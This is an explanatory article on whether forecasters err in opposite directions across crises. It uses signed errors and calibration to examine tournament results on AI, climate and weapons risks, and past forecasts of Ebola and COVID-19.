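# Whether forecasters are too doomy about some crises and too optimistic about others

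## What does it mean for forecasting errors to run in opposite directions?

A forecaster has mixed errors when their estimates tend to be too high in one subject and too low in another, such as too high for epidemics and too low for financial crashes. This matters because people who estimate the risk of a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or an AI disaster, often have an earlier record on smaller threats, and others use that record to decide how seriously to take the estimate. Labeling a forecaster a doomster or a Pollyanna based on that record is useful only if their errors point the same way across subjects, which they may not.

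A forecast is too doomy when it gives a bad outcome a higher probability, or a larger size, than the results support. It is too optimistic when the probability or the size is too low. Both terms describe the forecast's numbers, not the forecaster's mood, so a cheerful person who remembers epidemics as more common than they were can still be too doomy about them.

### From a question to a signed error

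A track record is built from resolved questions, which are forecasting questions whose answers are now known. Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts, specifies in writing beforehand what will count as a yes, then scores the forecasts once the outcome is known. It marks a question ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it if events overturn an assumption behind it. It scores neither kind, so a track record covers only questions that had a clear answer.

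A sensible forecaster begins with the base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened in the past. If a country entered recession in 9 of the last 60 years, the base rate for any one year is 15%. Careful forecasters can start from different base rates, because they might count recessions in that country, in all rich countries, or only since a banking reform.

One resolved question gives almost no evidence about whether a probability was right. A forecast of a 20% chance of a crash is 80 points too low if the crash happens and 20 points too high if it doesn't. We can only judge probabilities over a set of forecasts, by checking their calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities match the frequency of the events. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) give the example of a calibrated weather forecaster. On the days when the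 forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time.

The signed error is a cruder measure, and it is the one that shows direction:

signed error = average forecast − share of events that happened

For bad outcomes, a positive error (the forecast minus what happened) means the forecast was too doomy, and a negative error means it was too optimistic. Meteorologists average the same differences for quantities such as temperature and call the result the mean error. The National Weather Service's *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics* warns that a forecaster can get a perfect score on this measure if the errors cancel out.

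### Forty questions

Suppose a forecaster answers 40 questions about possible crises, 20 on epidemics and 20 on finance, and gives each crisis a 20% chance. Then 1 of the epidemics and 7 of the financial crises happen.

| Domain | Questions | Average forecast | Came true | Share | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics | 20 | 20% | 1 | 5% | +15 points |
| Finance | 20 | 20% | 7 | 35% | −15 points |
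| All | 40 | 20% | 8 | 20% | 0 |

This forecaster is perfectly calibrated in the bottom row, and the errors appear only in the rows for each domain. A domain is a subject area in which someone groups and scores forecasts. Gopalan and Hu point out that calibration is a guarantee on average over a whole population, so a model of disease risk can be calibrated for patients in general but not for those with a particular medical history. They also note that a predictor who always gives the overall average is perfectly calibrated. This forecaster did that by always giving 20%, the overall share, which took no ability to tell an epidemic from a bank run. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of a collection of subgroups at once. Scoring by domain is a limited version of multicalibration,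 with the subgroups chosen by hand.

The Brier score is a tougher test, but it doesn't show the direction of a forecaster's errors. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counting as 1 or 0, and lower is better. The forecaster above gets 0.16. Answers of 5% for every epidemic and 35% for every financial crisis would have got 0.1375, so the errors add 0.0225, which is 0.15 squared. A forecaster who was 15 points too optimistic about epidemics and 15 points too doomy about finance would lose exactly as much. One component of the Brier score also hides the direction of errors. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes it as the squared difference between the average forecast and the base rate of outcomes, so differences of +15 and −15 points give the same result.

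The zero in the bottom row also depends on the two domains having equally many questions. With 60 epidemic questions and 20 financial ones, and the same forecasts and frequencies, 10 of 80 events happen (12.5%) and the pooled signed error is +7.5 points. The forecaster now looks "too doomy" overall only because the sample contains more epidemic questions. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists, warns in a guide that pooling can skew the results towards whatever conditions are most common in the sample. It recommends splitting the sample into groups of similar cases, provided that each group keeps enough of them. Twenty questions per domain is not many, and it takes a significance test to judge whether luck alone could have produced the opposite errors.

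### Leaning, overprecision and compression

People often confuse a lean in one direction with two other faults, overprecision and compression. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) uses "height" for whether probabilities are too high or too low on average, and "width" for whether they spread too far apart or not far enough. A lean is a fault of height. Overprecision means being too sure of one's estimate, whichever way it is wrong, and is excessive width. Compression is too little width, with probabilities stated too close to the middle.

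Lean, overprecision and compression are easy to compare on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of an event with probability p are the logarithm of its odds, p/(1−p). On this scale, a lean adds a constant to every forecast, overprecision stretches forecasts away from the centre, and compression squeezes them towards it. The table shows forecasters who know the true chance and then distort it.

| True chance | Lean towards doom (odds doubled) | Overprecision (log-odds doubled) | Compression (log-odds halved) |
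|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.3% | 19% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 97% | 99.7% | 81% |

The last column shows the pattern that *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) calls conservatism, in which estimates of chances near zero are too high, estimates of chances near one are too low, and estimates around the middle have little error. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates overprecision with an expert who assigns a 1% chance to each of many events, 10% of which then happen. When the forecast is of a quantity, overprecision means giving too narrow a range. In an example from *The UK public is overconfident* (Egan, 2024), someone expects a project to take 12 to 14 days and it takes 25.

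The everyday word "overconfidence" can obscure the direction of a forecasting error. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy separate three meanings: overrating one's own performance, overrating it relative to other people's, and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate, which they call overprecision. None of these distinguishes pessimism from optimism. One person who is 95% sure of war and another who is 95% sure of peace can be equally overprecise. Egan scores a quiz by subtracting the share of correct answers from average confidence, so the result can be positive or negative, but a positive score means that people were too sure of their answers, whether or not those answers were gloomy.

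Statisticians can estimate height and width together by fitting a straight line to outcomes on the log-odds scale. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe how to interpret the line. A slope of 1 is ideal, a lower slope means the forecasts are too extreme, and a higher slope means they are too moderate. The intercept should be 0, and a negative intercept means overestimation. Signed errors use the opposite convention, so the two are easy to confuse.

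If a record contains only rare bad events, as in the top row of the table, an overprecise forecaster looks too optimistic and a compressed one looks too doomy. Distinguishing these faults from a real lean towards optimism or doom requires questions from the rest of the probability range. Compression can also produce mixed errors, with forecasts too high where bad outcomes are rare and too low where they are common, even if the forecaster treats every domain alike. Compression towards 50% does not explain the errors on the 40 questions, because it would have raised a 35% chance, and the forecaster said 20%. Compression towards the forecaster's own overall average would fit.

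### Deciding which outcome is bad

A signed error is meaningful only once someone has decided which outcome is the bad one. If the 20 financial questions are reworded from "Will there be a crisis?" to "Will the markets stay calm?", the same judgments become forecasts of 80%, calm prevails in 13 of 20 cases (65%), and the signed error changes from −15 to +15. Across all 40 questions, the average forecast is now 50% and the share that came true is 14 of 40 (35%), so the pooled error changes from zero to +15.

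In tournaments on mixed topics, "alternative A" may simply be the answer the question listed first, so calibration figures change when the labels do. Merkle and Hartman deal with this by reshuffling the labels many times and averaging the results. This suits a general comparison of contestants but can't show the direction of their errors, because the signed error always averages to zero over the two possible labellings of a yes/no question. They also discuss sorting answers by whether the status quo holds, but call that a partial solution because questions about continuous quantities often have no obvious status quo. It has a further drawback for a study of doom, because the status quo may be the bad outcome. One of the sample questions on Metaculus is "Will the US unemployment rate stay above 5% through November 2021?" The answer was no because the rate fell, so the change from the status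 quo was the good outcome.

More deaths are clearly worse, but people can disagree about whether faster adoption of a technology is better or worse. If a forecaster expects driverless lorries to outnumber the others by 2035 and it takes until 2045, a road-safety campaigner will call the forecast too optimistic, while a lorry driver worried about work will call it too doomy. Both are right given what they value, so more data won't settle the disagreement. Such forecasts are better scored as "too fast" or "too slow", or left out of a record of doom and optimism.

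Whichever labels and domain boundaries researchers choose, they have to write them down before the questions resolve. Anyone who already knows the results can pick the labels and groupings that produce the direction of error they hoped to find.

### A person, a profession, or the parts of one crisis

"Too doomy about some crises and too optimistic about others" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

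It can mean that the same person forecasts too high in some domains and too low in others. Testing this requires forecasts from that person in each domain, as in the 40 questions.

Saying that forecasting errors run in opposite directions can be a claim about a whole profession, whose average forecast is too high for one kind of event and too low for another. This can be true even if no single forecaster makes both kinds of error. For example, half the profession could be too doomy about everything but forecast only epidemics, while the other half is too optimistic about everything and forecasts only financial crises. Mixed errors can also be missing from the average even though every forecaster makes them. If half are too doomy about epidemics and too optimistic about finance, and the other half are the opposite, their errors can cancel out.

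Errors can also run in opposite directions within a single crisis, across forecasts of whether it starts, how people respond, and how bad it gets. Suppose a forecaster gives an outbreak a 10% chance and expects 100,000 deaths if it happens, when the better figures were 20% and 50,000. The forecaster was too optimistic about the start and too doomy about the severity, yet the expected toll is 10,000 deaths either way. Forecasts of severity are also harder to check, because many of them are conditional. Metaculus annuls a question about what will follow an event if the event does not happen, so these conditional forecasts can be scored only for crises that happened.

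People do judge a doomsayer separately on different stages of a crisis. According to a 2012 piece from the public radio station WBAA, many people in 2009 granted that those who had predicted the 2008 crash were right about the crisis, but thought them far too pessimistic about the recovery. The piece presents that second judgement as wrong. The two judgements were still consistent, because a forecaster can be right about the start of a crisis and wrong about its length.

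### What the direction changes for someone who hears a warning

Most people who hear a warning have to decide whether to act, and that decision usually depends on whether the probability exceeds a threshold. Gopalan and Hu calculate one for carrying an umbrella. If carrying it on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without it is a loss of 0.9, it's worth carrying whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. If the forecasts are calibrated, the listener only has to compare the stated probability with the threshold.

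Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of 20 epidemics and 20 banking crises, when the real risk is 5% for each epidemic and 35% for each banking crisis. A health ministry that prepares for any epidemic with a forecast chance of at least 10% would prepare for all 20, even though the real risk was below its threshold. A bank regulator who acts at 25% would not act on any of the banking forecasts, even though the real risk was above that threshold. If the two swapped thresholds, neither would make a wrong decision, so the harm depends on where the error falls relative to the threshold as well as on its size. In medicine, Van Calster and colleagues note that overestimating risk leads to overtreatment and underestimating it leads to undertreatment.

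Listeners do worst when they know only half of a forecaster's record. Someone who has seen only the epidemic questions concludes that the forecaster exaggerates by 15 points, and lowers the next financial warning from 20% to 5%. They should have raised it to 35%, and even leaving it at 20% would have been better.

Forecasters may also predict an event too often on purpose. According to the guide by the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, this may be justified when missing an event would have serious consequences, as with fog at an airport. Listeners need to know whether forecasters are doing this. Someone who already acts at a low probability because a miss would be terrible counts the precaution twice if the forecaster has raised the probability for the same reason.

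## What have scored tournaments shown about the same forecasters on different threats?

Forecasting tournaments give the most direct evidence on whether people are too pessimistic about some threats and too optimistic about others, because the organisers ask many people the same questions, record their answers as numbers and later compare them with what happened. Few tournaments have covered several kinds of threat. In the largest that did, held in 2022, forecasters overestimated how fast some technologies would advance and underestimated others, but both errors may mean that they misjudged the danger in the same direction.

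### Experts who expected too much change

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began scoring experts in the 1980s. He had noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made it hard to see what their expertise consisted of (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Over about two decades he collected forecasts from 284 experts, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Many of the questions had three possible answers: no change, more of something (such as economic growth), or less of it.

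Tetlock compared experts by outlook, including "boomsters", who expected growth and ingenuity to overcome most problems, and "doomsters", who expected limits and breakdown. Outlook explained little about who was accurate, but how they reasoned explained more. "Hedgehogs", who interpreted events through one big idea, did worse than "foxes", who drew on many. Experts also tended to overpredict change.

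Forecasters who overpredict change can look too doomy or too optimistic, depending on the question. Suppose an expert always gives a 30% chance that things will get worse, 40% that they will stay the same and 30% that they will get better, but these outcomes actually happen 15%, 70% and 15% of the time. The expert is then 15 points too doomy on the question "Will it get worse?" and 15 points too optimistic on "Will it get better?" If the questions were about crises in one domain and hoped-for improvements in another, the expert would seem too doomy about the first and too optimistic about the second, although both errors come from overpredicting change.

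Some experts defended their false alarms as "the right mistake", arguing, for example, that overestimating the Soviet threat was safer than underestimating it. Tetlock tested this defence by rescoring the forecasts with smaller penalties for errors the expert considered less serious. The adjustment narrowed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes but did not close it, so caution was not the only reason for the hedgehogs' worse record.

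### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. The rest were superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records on short-term questions. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a tournament funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency.

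According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups of only experts or only superforecasters, and then joined mixed groups. They could revise their individual forecasts along the way, and they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. They stopped updating at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

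Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* discusses whether this could have biased the superforecasters. To partly address the problem, the organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts. But someone can accurately predict a group's views even when the whole group is wrong.

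The table below shows the overall medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median domain expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
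| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

In percentage points, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. But the ratios were similar, with experts giving about eight times the superforecasters' probability of extinction from AI and about seven times their probability of extinction from nuclear war. Experts therefore look especially gloomy about AI only when the gap is measured in percentage points.

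The experts were also not a random sample of their fields. Readers of the announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

### How the first 38 questions turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The table shows results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are standard tests of AI systems' mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

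| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% chance of the result | 21.4% | Higher than expected |
| MMLU score | 7.2% chance of the result | 25% | Higher than expected |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% chance of the result | 43.5% | Higher than expected |
| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened |
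| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Across the four AI questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. These are large misses, but the questions were not independent tests, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores.

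Both groups overestimated green technology, and here the experts were further off. The experts' median forecast for carbon capture was 60 times the actual amount, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. A general habit of overpredicting change, like the one Tetlock found, would explain the climate forecasts but not the AI ones.

The two groups were almost equally accurate overall, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

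Part of the reason is that many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change does well on carbon capture, which barely grew, and very badly on AI benchmarks. Its overall score hides this difference, just as a pooled signed error of zero can hide opposite errors in two domains.

### Opposite errors about technology, perhaps the same error about danger

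The forecasters expected AI to advance more slowly than it did and green technology to advance faster. Cheap clean hydrogen and working carbon capture reduce the danger from climate change, so overestimating them was too optimistic. If faster AI progress means more danger, underestimating it was too optimistic as well. On that assumption, these results don't show forecasters being too doomy about one threat and too optimistic about the other.

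The assumption is open to dispute. An AI system that wins a mathematics medal harms nobody, and someone who expects AI mainly to cure diseases would call forecasts of slow AI progress too doomy. In a spring 2026 survey that the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters predicted that AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years would be positive. People who disagree about whether AI will be good on balance can also disagree about whether the errors in the same six results were mixed.

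The carbon capture question is also a weak test of forecasts about warming. The world emits around 40 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year, so capturing 0.60 million tonnes would have removed about 0.0015% of that. A forecaster could be wrong by a factor of 60 about carbon capture and still be right about how much the planet will warm. The tournament includes a question on global temperature, but it won't resolve until 2030.

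The questions on weapons are closer to real catastrophes, but they are even less useful for telling whether forecasters are too doomy or too optimistic. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance to each of ten unrelated disasters, and none happens. The signed error is +2 percentage points, which looks slightly too doomy. But the chance of seeing no disasters was 82% if the real risk of each was 2%, and 98% if it was 0.2%. Ten non-events therefore barely help distinguish a well-calibrated forecaster from one who is ten times too doomy.

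The experts who underestimated AI were mostly not the ones who overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture, because the domain experts on AI questions were AI specialists. The superforecasters are better evidence of whether the same people make both errors, because they were generalists. But their medians describe the group, and different superforecasters may have made the two errors.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether accuracy on these questions correlated with views on long-run risk. It divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of the dangers by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy may not bear on extinction risk at all, but this method would have missed a lean toward pessimism or optimism anyway, because accuracy scores ignore the direction of errors. A better test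 would compare each person's signed error on AI with their estimate of AI risk. The two may be connected, since superforecasters gave lower probabilities than the other group to both AI progress and AI catastrophe, but that compares only two groups.

### High on one risk, high on the others

The tournament provides better evidence on whether some people are generally gloomier than others. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023 that estimates of different risks were "highly correlated across topics." Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological threats and nuclear weapons.

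This counts against one version of mixed errors, in which people who are gloomier than their peers about pandemics are typically more optimistic than their peers about AI. But forecasters could still make mixed errors relative to the true risks. Suppose the true risk is 1% for a pandemic and 30% for an AI disaster. One forecaster estimates 2% and 5%, another 4% and 10%, and a third 8% and 20%. Their estimates of the two risks are perfectly correlated, and the third forecaster is the gloomiest about both, yet all three overestimate the pandemic risk and underestimate the AI risk.

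So the correlation can help someone adjust for differences between forecasters, but it can't show how high the group's estimates should be overall. An organisation that trusted the first forecaster on AI because they seemed "less alarmist" about pandemics would choose the worst AI estimate of the three.

Some of the correlation may also come from how people use numbers. If some people rarely write anything below 1% while others readily write 0.001%, the first group will look gloomier about every rare danger, even if both groups hold the same beliefs. In a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the researchers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they asked for percentages. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible to this effect, though nobody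 had tested it on them.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the forecasters most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts over the long range but not the short range. These forecasters also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. In four months of discussion, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters changed the other side's views much.

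Karger and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will embarrass them soon. That would make the long-range forecasts less trustworthy than the short-range ones. But people who sincerely believe that AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable would also give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and extreme ones for the long range, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which explanation is right.

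The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all of the worried participants were experts. The institute reported that the worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12%. At least one group must be badly wrong. Their disagreement is far larger than the gap between superforecasters and experts on any AI question that has resolved.

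### Scored forecasts of AI progress and harm

Forecasters often underestimated AI progress before and after the 2022 tournament. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest on AI benchmarks with professional superforecasters in 2021 and a follow-up for 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that progress was faster than forecasters predicted both times.

A group much more worried about AI did better on the benchmarks, but not on everything. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters had some experience in AI, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every human task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on tests of open-ended machine-learning research and advanced mathematics.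 They were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and about 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems.

The survey questions most closely related to danger asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three increases happened. The forecasts averaged about 52%, a signed error of −48 points, so forecasters were too optimistic. With only three questions, the size of that error depends heavily on the 30% forecast. The ratings also measure what a model could help someone do, not whether anyone has been hurt. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question has no score.

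Most of these forecasters had high estimates of long-run danger, but they did not generally exaggerate near-term danger, and they were too optimistic on the biological and chemical risk question. They did overestimate public worry, expecting 2% of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem when the figure was about 0.6%. People can thus underestimate the technical danger in a crisis while overestimating public alarm about it.

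Another biological forecast was wrong in the same direction. In a July 2025 study of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters, most experts expected AI to cross a critical threshold no earlier than 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had already crossed it in early 2025. Participants thought recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Nobody can score that estimate yet, because it is about epidemics rather than AI abilities.

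The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, should eventually provide a much longer record. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* as a monthly survey of 339 experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Its early forecasts have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. A system reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that a score of 33% meant solving 5 problems out of 15, so two or three lucky solutions would change the score substantially.

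Murphy and colleagues also found wide disagreement within the panel. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, but a quarter of the experts put it above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

The table gives the direction of error for the main forecasts with a clear numerical result.

| Forecast | Median forecast | Result | Direction |
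|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench score, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| OSWorld score for computer use, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Combined annualised revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Hard programming benchmark, 2026 (LEAP experts) | 14% | At least 33% | Too slow |
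| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 (LEAP experts) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Probably too slow |

Forecasters have responded to at least some of their 2022 errors. Among 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, expectations of AI's impact by 2040 rose, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as experts did. In the later survey, superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks sooner than experts did. Anyone who adjusts today's forecasts for the 2022 errors may therefore be correcting for something forecasters have already changed.

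Forecasters often underestimate AI progress, but not always. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while AI experts came closer. Leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, but only slightly. A single forecaster's record can also be mixed. *Hurtling through 2026* checks one forecaster's predictions for the year. AI had easily met one by solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, but in the middle of the year it could not yet meet another, which was to write an excellent ten-hour text adventure from a single paragraph.

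Outside AI, forecasters show signs of leaning towards doom. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) notes that Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, applies a "pessimism calibration" to its experts' forecasts. A much larger comparison covers about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened across those domains, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. This is consistent with crowds being well calibrated overall but biased on particular subjects, although the biases could all run in the same direction.

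## Which past crises did experts overestimate, and which did they underestimate?

Epidemiologists, economists, military analysts and climate scientists have all made large errors in both directions. US government epidemiologists projected far more Ebola cases in 2014 than occurred, and infectious-disease experts expected too few COVID-19 deaths in 2020. American economists missed the inflation of 2021, then gave nearly even odds to an economic contraction in 2023 that did not happen. In most of these professions, different people made the two errors, so we can learn something about the profession from them but little about any one forecaster. The economists are the main exception, because a single survey panel made both errors.

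Several famous overestimates were conditional scenarios rather than forecasts. A forecast predicts what will happen, allowing for how people are likely to respond, while a conditional scenario describes what would happen under a stated condition, such as nobody doing anything more to stop an outbreak. If people do act, a low death toll doesn't show whether the scenario was right or wrong, but researchers can sometimes work out how much of the gap between the scenario and the actual toll is due to the response.

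### Ebola in 2014

In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (2014), Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015. They used case reports up to late August, when Liberia's total was doubling every 15 to 20 days. In their model, a patient's rate of infecting others depended on whether the patient was in a treatment unit, in a safer community setting or at home without isolation. To allow for unreported cases, they multiplied the total by 2.5, which gave the widely quoted figure of 1.4 million.

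The whole West African Ebola outbreak ended with 28,616 reported cases, according to *Projections of epidemic transmission and estimation of vaccination impact*. The projection of 550,000 reported cases was therefore about 19 times too high. The 1.4 million projection is not a fair comparison because it includes unreported cases.

But the projection assumed no additional interventions or changes in behaviour. In another scenario in the same paper, health workers isolated about 70% of patients by late December, and the epidemic was almost over by 20 January. Meltzer and colleagues wrote that the higher figures would become "very unlikely" as aid arrived, and CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) called the estimates "a warning and a call to action." The agency gave no probability for either scenario, so we cannot calculate a signed error.

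The comparison with reported cases is still informative, especially by country. The table's September figures come from Meltzer and colleagues, the October figures from Washington and Meltzer's *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (2015), and the December figures from CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015).

| Country and date in 2014 | Projected cases | Reported cases | Projected ÷ reported |
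|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia, 9 September | 2,618 | 2,407 | 1.1 |
| Sierra Leone, 13 September | 1,505 | 1,620 | 0.9 |
| Liberia, 31 October | 23,000 | 6,525 | 3.5 |
| Liberia, 27 December | 226,000 | 8,012 | 28 |
| Sierra Leone, 27 December | 7,600 | 9,409 | 0.8 |

One team's model projected far too many cases for Liberia and somewhat too few for Sierra Leone. The Sierra Leone error is more surprising because the country had more cases than the model projected if no further action were taken, even though aid did arrive.

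Washington and Meltzer give enough detail to split up Liberia's gap of about 16,500 cases at the end of October. They refitted the model to what had happened, then removed the treatment units, community care centres and safer burials. That added 9,097 cases, or about 55% of the gap. The other 7,400 or so could reflect changes that began before 23 September, when their calculation starts, or a projection that was too pessimistic. The split is rough because it relies on the same model that produced the projection.

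Other teams overestimated the outbreak even when they assumed a better response. A Columbia University team's forecasts for Liberia were too high in both its "no change" and its "improved" scenarios, according to *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak*. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* describes another analysis whose best case was 40,000 cases in one Liberian county, about five times what the whole country had reported by late December. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) cites a review of published forecasts of the outbreak, in which only 37% of the predictions were within 50% of the actual number of deaths and four of seven "best case" predictions were too high.

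Modellers were probably too doomy about Ebola in 2014, but by much less than a factor of 19. How much less depends partly on whether the projection changed the outcome. *Ebola in West Africa*, a later account of the CDC's role, credits the worst-case scenarios with helping to bring about the international response. If that's right, the projection that people now mock helped reduce the number of cases.

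Ebola forecasts have sometimes also been too low. In the outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, some model forecasts made just before October missed a sharp rise in cases.

### COVID-19 in 2020

Imperial College London's March 2020 estimate of about half a million British deaths also assumed that nobody would act to slow the virus. The expert surveys from that spring are better evidence because respondents said what they thought would happen.

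McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed American infectious-disease modellers 13 times between February and May 2020 for *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*. Forty-one experts took part, and about 19 answered each week. In five of the surveys, they predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. Their combined predictions ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000, all below the reported total of 336,802.

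The experts were even further off about the near future in the first four surveys, when their combined prediction of reported cases at the end of the same week was on average 51% too low. In the other nine surveys, the average error was 2.5%. Recchia and colleagues note that, for 29 March, 15 of 18 modellers gave a highest figure that was below the actual count.

However, the combined forecasts were much less wrong than the medians suggest. McAndrew and Reich averaged the experts' probabilities, and the resulting 90% ranges contained the final death toll in every survey that asked about it. On 16 March, when the United States had reported fewer than 200 deaths, the pooled probability of more than 250,000 was 45%. Planning for the whole range instead of the median would have prepared people for what happened.

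Recchia and colleagues surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public. Nearly all the experts responded between 7 and 12 April 2020. They were mostly statisticians, modellers and clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists. The researchers recruited the experts through social media. The table shows the medians.

| Question about the end of 2020 | Experts | Public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
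| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.55 |

Experts and the public were both too pessimistic on some questions about the virus and too optimistic on others. The experts expected too few deaths in their own country but thought the virus was about twice as lethal worldwide as it was. The public was much further off, with median estimates about 11 times too high for the worldwide death rate and about 25 times too low for the number of British infections.

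Only the number of deaths is a direct count, though. Recchia and colleagues estimated the other outcomes. For the worldwide death rate, they applied one set of age-specific risks to the world's population. If the real risk at a given age was higher in countries with weaker health care, the experts' worldwide figure was closer to the true rate than it appears.

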